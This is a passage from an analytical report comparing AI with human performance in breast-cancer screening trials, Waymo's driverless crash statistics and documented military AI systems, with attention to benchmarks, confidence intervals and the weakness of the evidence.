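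The first analysis covered 80,033 women and was mainly a safety check. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. In the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI (338 cancers) and 5.0 without it (262 cancers). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI increased detection by 29 per cent and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

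Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are often fast-growing, and some are tumours that a radiologist overlooked.

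Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributed the 12 per cent difference to AI.

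The detection rate, meaning the share of real cases found, did rise significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. The researchers counted a cancer as real if it appeared either at screening or in the interval afterwards:

detection rate = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This gives 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without. About two-thirds of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The rest comes from the drop in interval cancers, which could be due to chance.

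Two random groups of this size should contain nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cases may be chance. Others are probably tumours that would otherwise have been diagnosed more than two years later, so finding them now allowed earlier treatment. But some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms, and these raise the detection rate as much as dangerous ones do. The position paper interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but overdiagnosed cancers can have the same features. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

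Results from other countries agree with the Swedish ones. In Denmark, screening with AI found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 7.0 before its introduction, and false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. In Germany, the PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the report on PRAIM, explains that Germany has too few radiologists for the work and that they read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Neither study randomised women, and in Germany the radiologists themselves chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, screening with AI found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women in all three countries, so the increase is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of one programme.

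There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. The largest study in live care is probably *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. It tested a tool that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, but most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so the study could easily have missed a benefit to a few. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, so independent replication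 would be valuable.

Microsoft plans a comparable step for MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the same patients independently. The company has given no start date.

### The same software in two populations

Whether a screening programme does more good than harm depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose software and radiologists together find 80 per cent of cancers and raise a false alarm for 1.5 per cent of healthy women, close to the results in the Swedish AI group. They screen 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, which is also close to the Swedish rate, and then 10,000 younger women, of whom only 10 have it.

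| Per 10,000 women screened | 80 have cancer | 10 have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 80% of 80 = 64 | 80% of 10 = 8 |
| Cancers missed | 16 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1.5% of 9,920 = 149 | 1.5% of 9,990 = 150 |
| Share of women called back who have cancer | 64 of 213, or 30% | 8 of 158, or 5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of cancers found falls by seven-eighths. For each cancer found, about two healthy women in the first group go through further scans, and perhaps a biopsy, compared with about 19 in the second. A health service might reasonably accept that ratio in the first group but not in the second, although the software performs equally well in both. The main remaining danger in the first group is that the 16 women whose cancer went unnoticed may ignore a lump because they have just had a clear result. In the second group, needless procedures are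 the larger concern.

None of this shows up in overall accuracy, which is about 98 per cent in both groups. A program that declared every woman healthy would score higher, at 99.2 per cent in the first group and 99.9 per cent in the second. The example also shows why the lack of healthy patients in the MAI-DxO study matters so much. Without them there is no false-alarm rate, and without that rate nobody can fill in the third row of the table for a family doctor's patients, most of whom have nothing rare or serious.

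### Better at what, and than whom?

Very few trials of medical AI have measured whether patients live longer or stay healthier. One is Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3 per cent in the group without. The result only just reached statistical significance, so the trial needs repeating, but choosing favourable test cases cannot inflate a result measured in deaths. MASAI has no comparable result, because a difference in breast cancer deaths would take many years to appear. It was also too short to show whether radiologists who rely on AI lose some of their own skill.

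The best-supported claim for now is that radiologists using AI, usually working alone, find more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with about as many false alarms and far less reading. The evidence comes from one country's public programme and one software product. MAI-DxO outperformed doctors by a larger margin, but the evidence for it is weaker. It named the right disease more often than a generalist working alone, in written cases about people who were mostly or all ill. It may well prove better than doctors at much more than that, but no one has yet compared it with specialists on a group of patients that includes healthy people.

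## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Driverless taxis have a safety record in real traffic, whereas most comparisons of AI with doctors rely on stored or simulated cases. Waymo has by far the largest published record. Its cars have had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and far fewer that hurt anyone. The size of the gap depends on which crashes and which drivers researchers count, and the result applies only to Waymo.

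### Waymo's comparison

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Per million miles, they had 0.67 crashes that hurt anyone inside or outside the car, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rounded rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo's cars had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

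The table gives injury rates by city, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals show how far chance alone could have shifted each rate. They are calculated from Waymo's rates and mileages using the exact Poisson method, which the company also uses.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
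| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Even the upper end of each interval is far below the human benchmark. There were only three serious crashes, but the same method gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, so the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough. The intervals don't account for error in the human benchmark, which is harder to measure than the cars' record.

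### How the benchmark works

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers use police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where its cars operate, and divide the number of crashes by official estimates of the miles people drove there. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven few miles. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

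NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. To account for the missing crashes, Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the benchmark instead of 82 per cent. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit every city. However, its cars also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and that comparison doesn't use the correction.

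Human drivers also crash more often in dense districts, where taxis find many of their passengers. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 crashes per million miles. If the taxis do 75 per cent of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the official mileage estimates are annual averages.

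Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile can make the fleet look twice as bad as it is. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but 1 crashed car per 100 miles. If a driverless car covers 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the fleet also has 1 crashed car per 100 miles, and comparing that with the human figure of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the driverless car crashes twice as often. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes instead of vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

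### The insurers' study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It uses crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies then had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers usually report only more serious crashes to the police, and they often leave those unreported too.

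To compare the two fairly, the researchers read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 crashes of driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

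The result depends heavily on this screening. The researchers judged another 308 incidents with driverless Waymos too minor to report. Including them would have raised the rate to about 7 per million miles, well above the human rate. But 39 of the 64 crashes they did count were only a "maybe", and counting them was a cautious choice that worked against Waymo. Without them, the rate would have been 0.5, or 88 per cent below the human rate.

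Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 4 per cent higher, but this figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate. The company's later record in Austin, over 21 million miles, is much better evidence.

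Most of the difference between the institute's 68 per cent and Waymo's 82 per cent arises because the institute's main figure includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 81 per cent lower. Both rates are about two-fifths of those Waymo publishes. The institute's researchers generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, which lowers Waymo's rate. They also did not correct for unreported crashes or weight the human figures by location, which lowers the rate for human drivers. It is partly luck that these choices nearly cancel out, but it is reassuring that two quite different methods both find a large gap.

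The studies disagree most about San Francisco, where the institute found a gap of 35 per cent and Waymo found one of 90 per cent. The type of crash again explains part of this, because the institute's gap rises to 76 per cent for injury crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from the data on human drivers. Waymo (2025) explains in the release notes to its data that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries. The institute's figures fit this. Of the recorded human crashes around San Francisco, 53 per cent involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports also contributes to the difference. The institute also took its human figures from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. Both problems make human drivers look safer than they probably are on the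 streets the cars use, so 35 per cent is likely to be an underestimate.

Both studies also show which crashes the cars avoid. In the institute's data, driverless Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40 per cent lower than for human-driven cars, though that difference could be chance. Waymo reports the largest fall in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of the 404 expected from the benchmark. It also reports nine injury crashes with cyclists instead of an expected 65. The institute found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers have, but that is too few to show whether the cars were better or worse than people at avoiding them.

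### Which human drivers?

The average driver is a lenient benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026) argues that human driving is far too low a standard and prefers public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. Teoh and colleagues agree that being safer than the average driver does not make a car safe. They treat how people actually drive and how well people could drive as separate questions, both worth asking.

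The average human driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what would happen if driverless cars replaced ordinary traffic. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a driverless taxi needs a stricter benchmark, the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers. Nobody can calculate that rate directly, because nobody knows how many miles these people drive. In some of its tests, Waymo instead compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18 per cent of the human benchmark, and careful drivers would find it hard to beat that because other people would still crash into them.

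Driverless taxis would replace many professional drivers, who may be a fairer benchmark than the public. In July 2026, the campaign group Open Plans and a Hunter College research programme led by Sam Schwartz, New York City's former traffic commissioner, made this comparison. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo had about 67 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, but also claimed that it had 1.5 times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

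The claim about serious crashes rested on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 crashes of New York's for-hire vehicles in 1.75 billion miles, or 0.014 and 0.009 crashes per million miles. City Journal pointed out in a critical article that the confidence intervals overlapped, from 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and from 0.005 to 0.015 for New York. The researchers had conceded that the true rates might be comparable.

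City Journal also found a more basic fault, which is that New York's taxi regulator counts only "critical" injuries, such as those that threaten life, while the city's broader category of serious injury includes concussions and fractures. Among all New York vehicles there were about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, but among taxis and ride-hail cars there was only about one. If those figures were comparable, professional drivers would almost never seriously injure anyone without also killing someone. At the citywide ratio, they would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about one-eighth of theirs.

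*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) examines one of the three Waymo crashes. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. The case shows that three crashes can tell us little about how a fleet drives. But excluding this crash would be fair only if researchers also excluded blameless drivers from the New York figures.

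The researchers retracted the safety analysis, citing "data discrepancies" in the city's crash figures and definitions (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). Their revised report found that Waymo had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes and 87 per cent fewer serious or fatal ones than New York's for-hire vehicles (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). City Journal's rough correction had come very close to the 87 per cent figure.

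Even the revised comparison compares Waymo's cars in other cities with drivers in New York, where Waymo has tested only a few cars, with a person at the wheel and no passengers. Differences in speed limits and street layout could favour either side. The current version of the study, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but recommends that operators compare their cars with professional drivers before they can get a licence. That seems reasonable, provided cities publish crash and mileage data in consistent categories. Waymo says no public source yet provides such data across a wide range of crash types.

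### Newer cars and empty cars

Waymo's cars are newer than most vehicles on the road, so part of their advantage could come from better brakes and other safety equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with Waymo by comparing liability insurance claims. In an early study over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a larger study over 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

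The age of the car explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's rate of property-damage claims was 12 per cent of the general rate and 14 per cent of the rate for newer cars, so newer cars had about one-seventh fewer of these claims than average. They had about one-fifth fewer injury claims. Unlike the crash rates, claims also give some indication of blame, because people claim against a driver they hold responsible. However, Waymo employees helped write the study, and cars from 2021 are no longer new.

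Driverless cars also have fewer injury crashes partly because they often have nobody on board to hurt, which is unrelated to driving skill. Of the 64 crashed Waymos in the institute's study, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used crash reports from all operators to estimate the size of this effect. Someone was injured in 66 per cent of comparable human crashes but in only 28 per cent of driverless ones. The driverless share rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone.

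Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the car drives better. The airbag figures are a better measure of the driving, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The safety gain could shrink if driverless taxis add traffic. The Open Plans study estimated that they would need about 15 per cent more miles than New York's ride-hail cars to carry passengers the same distance. If they replaced other cars, this would reduce the safety gain only slightly, since a fleet with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five times as far to have as many. This doesn't apply to trips that people would otherwise have made by train, which put extra cars on the road.

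### How independent is the evidence?

Most of the data come from Waymo. The law requires it to report crashes, NHTSA can investigate gaps in its reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. But Waymo supplies the mileage voluntarily and writes the descriptions of its own crashes. The institute's study relied on both, so it is only partly independent.

Jang found that operators' descriptions of crashes can mislead. A language model used them to classify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, a separate record of the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang concluded that the operators' framing had influenced the model, even though it was instructed to consider only the contact between the vehicles. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but some descriptions also left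 out facts. In about 18 per cent of the crashes in which an airbag inflated, the description didn't mention it, so a reader could take them for minor bumps. The institute's researchers avoided this error by treating every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable. Insurance claims provide a further check because they start with the people who were hit.

### Other operators

Waymo's results don't show whether another company's cars are safe, because those cars have different sensors and software and may drive on different streets. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, but took them off the road in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars that year and 16 of driverless Waymos. They could not tell whether Cruise's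 cars crashed more often per mile, because they had no comparable mileage data for Cruise.

The same problem affects companies that are still operating. They must report crashes to NHTSA but not the distance their cars drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The institute attributed ten police-reportable crashes, including those with a supervisor on board, to Amazon's Zoox between 2021 and 2024. Whether that is a good or bad record depends on how far the cars drove.

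Jang's study compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, so it doesn't need mileage data. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. When Jang left out the dominant operator, the ratio was 14 to 100. This suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead, although the confidence interval was wide, from 0 to 45. The ratio doesn't show how often driverless cars crash, and a car that brakes abruptly could lower its ratio by getting hit from behind more often.

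Waymo's past results may also not apply to its future cars or to new cities. Its totals combine many versions of the software, and older versions may have driven differently from the current one. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places Waymo enters later, and 89 per cent of the miles in Waymo's own comparison come from the three largely snow-free areas where it keeps most of its cars.

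## What is known about the performance of military systems?

Armed forces do not publish data comparable to Waymo's mileage and crash records. Several governments have confirmed that they use machine learning, but they rarely disclose how often it is right. Most public figures come from simulators, manufacturers or journalists, and none shows that a machine-learning component outperforms people in combat.

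### Documented roles

The best-documented role is image analysis. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone and satellite imagery. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which puts possible targets on a map for staff to accept or reject. In 2024 an official at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, confirmed to Bloomberg that such software had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the deputy defence secretary made Maven a formal programme in March 2026.

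Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are among the few public comparisons of a military image system with people, but they are old and the software has probably improved. Researchers at Georgetown University found that year that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is a gain in speed, and if the error rate stays the same, a staff that handles more targets also makes more mistakes.

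Official and journalistic accounts of Israel's military systems conflict. The military has confirmed that a system called the Gospel helps it to produce targets quickly. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that, according to intelligence officers, a second system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. These sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, although the military knew that roughly one in ten was wrong. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No independent body has published a test that could show which account is correct.

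Among military uses of machine learning, drone guidance has spread fastest. Most attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often cuts it in the last stage of flight. With guidance software, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it in the video and steers the drone into it without the link. According to a CSIS paper, target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote it, estimated in 2025 that such aids raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The improvement is probably real, since a jammed drone without guidance usually misses. But the estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and a hit rate doesn't measure how often the software followed the wrong vehicle.

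Claims that drones now carry out whole missions alone are less certain. The CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Loose use of these terms makes such contradictions easy. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that writers routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

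Autonomous military systems don't always use machine learning. In air defence, Patriot batteries and the Phalanx guns on warships have been able to fire automatically for decades by following rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning is used mainly in newer counter-drone equipment, to distinguish drones from birds and other clutter. Most public evidence of how well this works comes from manufacturers.

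The US Air Force uses machine learning to predict which aircraft parts will fail. This should be the easiest military use of it to evaluate, because a mechanic can remove the part and inspect it. But in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the military services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently measure its results.

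### Better than a fighter pilot?

The most famous claim of better-than-human performance comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in close combat with guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, in all five rounds.

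The simulator gave the program the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft at every moment, which is information no pilot has. A real pilot has to find the opponent by eye and radar, estimate what it is doing and keep it in sight while turning hard enough to risk blacking out. The human in the contest was spared the physical strain but lacked the sensations of flight and much of the view from a real cockpit.

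The contest rules also helped the program by allowing it to fire while the two aircraft flew head-on towards each other. It often won with this shot, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The program could take the shot every time because crashing had no consequences for it. The contest showed that a learned program could manoeuvre and aim extremely well when it had complete information about a single opponent, but did not test whether it could find an enemy or tell one from a friend.

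DARPA and the Air Force continued the work in real flight with the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it and make it imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A carried safety pilots, but according to DARPA they never had to take over during the dogfights.

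These flights are good evidence that learned software can control a fast jet close to another aircraft while following safety rules, which the 2020 program did not have to do. But 21 flights are too few to estimate how often rare failures occur, and the team repeatedly changed the software between flights. DARPA declined to say who won, so the public can't tell whether the software was better or worse than the pilot. Neither aircraft fired a weapon or faced an enemy trying to deceive its sensors.

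In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in three trials of long-range combat, one of them against a real aircraft. The software manoeuvred the fighter and told the pilot on board when to fire. These trials were closer to modern air warfare than a gun duel is, because sensors matter more than tight turns in long-range combat. Saab did not publish the number of wins and losses.

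In 2025 the US Air Force published results from experiments in which software and officers planned simulated air battles. It judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the officers' plans. This compares the best of several programs with the officers as a group. A fairer comparison would choose the best program in one set of exercises and test it in another, alongside the best human team.

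### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot system did not use machine learning, but these shootdowns are the best-documented precedent for what can happen when soldiers rely on an automated weapon.

On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. British investigators found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted the software's broad criteria. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another battery reacted to a false missile track and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

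In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record. The system had done well at its main task, engaging all nine of the enemy missiles it was meant to stop. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while about 60 batteries were scanning the sky, so Patriot had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. If there were two million opportunities, a system that made this fatal mistake once in a million times would still be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

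The same arithmetic produces many false alarms when a screening programme looks for a rare cancer. Tests on a range can easily miss the problem. If engineers fire 20 target missiles at a battery and fly 20 friendly aircraft past it, they learn a great deal about how it handles missiles, but almost nothing about a one-in-a-million error, because 20 flights are too few to reveal it.

The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The crews could override it, but they had little time and few other sources of information. These cases are a good reason not to count a human's ability to override a system as a complete safeguard.

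### Why confidence is harder to earn

In war, the enemy deliberately changes the environment by looking for the inputs that cause errors and then supplying more of them. Overgrown stop signs can also cause errors on the road, but nobody is trying to make them more common.

An enemy has a reason to exploit a detector's weaknesses, so a correctly measured miss rate can become obsolete. In another invented example, a detector misses 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles and 50 per cent of those under a certain kind of netting. If 2 per cent of the test vehicles have the netting, the detector misses about 2 per cent overall. Once the enemy notices the weakness and covers 80 per cent of its vehicles, the detector misses about 40 per cent.

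Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, describes a small test of a detector in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training the detector on US Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to approach it without being noticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. Engineers could add somersaults to the training data, but the Marines would then switch to tactics that the data didn't include.

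Realistic data are also scarce. Waymo's cars drive in ordinary traffic every day, but most armies rarely fight the enemy they are preparing for. Ukraine's army is an exception, but video of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may be of little use for recognising ships in the Pacific. Even combat data often lack confirmed answers to check the software against. In the breast-screening studies, a biopsy showed whether the software had been right. After an air strike in hostile territory, often nobody can check who was in the building, and the attacker may record the dead as the people it meant to kill. A system trained or evaluated on such records can look more accurate than it is.

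Secrecy prevents outsiders from filling these gaps. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on its reviews of any particular autonomous weapon. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a published list of a detector's weaknesses to evade it. But secrecy also hides weak evidence, and the public cannot tell when it is justified.

People put at risk by military systems have less say over them than people do in healthcare or transport. A patient can refuse a scan, and a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with driverless taxis can still complain to a city or regulator that has some power over the taxis. Civilians near a military target cannot refuse or complain to such a body, and they may not know that software helped to choose the target.

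### What policy demands

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

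In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official made the stronger claim that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule. An officer could exercise judgement by choosing an area and a time limit, then leave the weapon to find targets there on its own.

As written, the directive's testing requirements are demanding. The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review. Before fielding, officials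 must also check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly and that someone will monitor changes in its data and surroundings.

However, the directive sets no failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Including the mission in the definition is sensible, because a weapon that never fired would cause no unintended attacks but would be useless. The directive leaves officials to decide what counts as sufficient or acceptable.

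The senior reviews also do not cover much of the machine learning now in use. They exempt semi-autonomous weapons, including those that suggest targets or guide themselves to a target picked by an operator, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles and drones. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, and Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for limits on waivers and for more transparency. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover command software that can choose targets and direct the drones that attack them.

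In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued the new version. The memorandum calls for AI to be reliable and controllable, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets rules for all military AI, not only weapons. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and it ties the level of approval to the level of risk. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises its standard for human involvement as "appropriate human oversight". Like the American directive, this leaves what counts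 as "appropriate" to be decided later. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency, has also published a short introduction to methods for assuring AI and autonomous systems, but it doesn't set criteria that a project can pass or fail.

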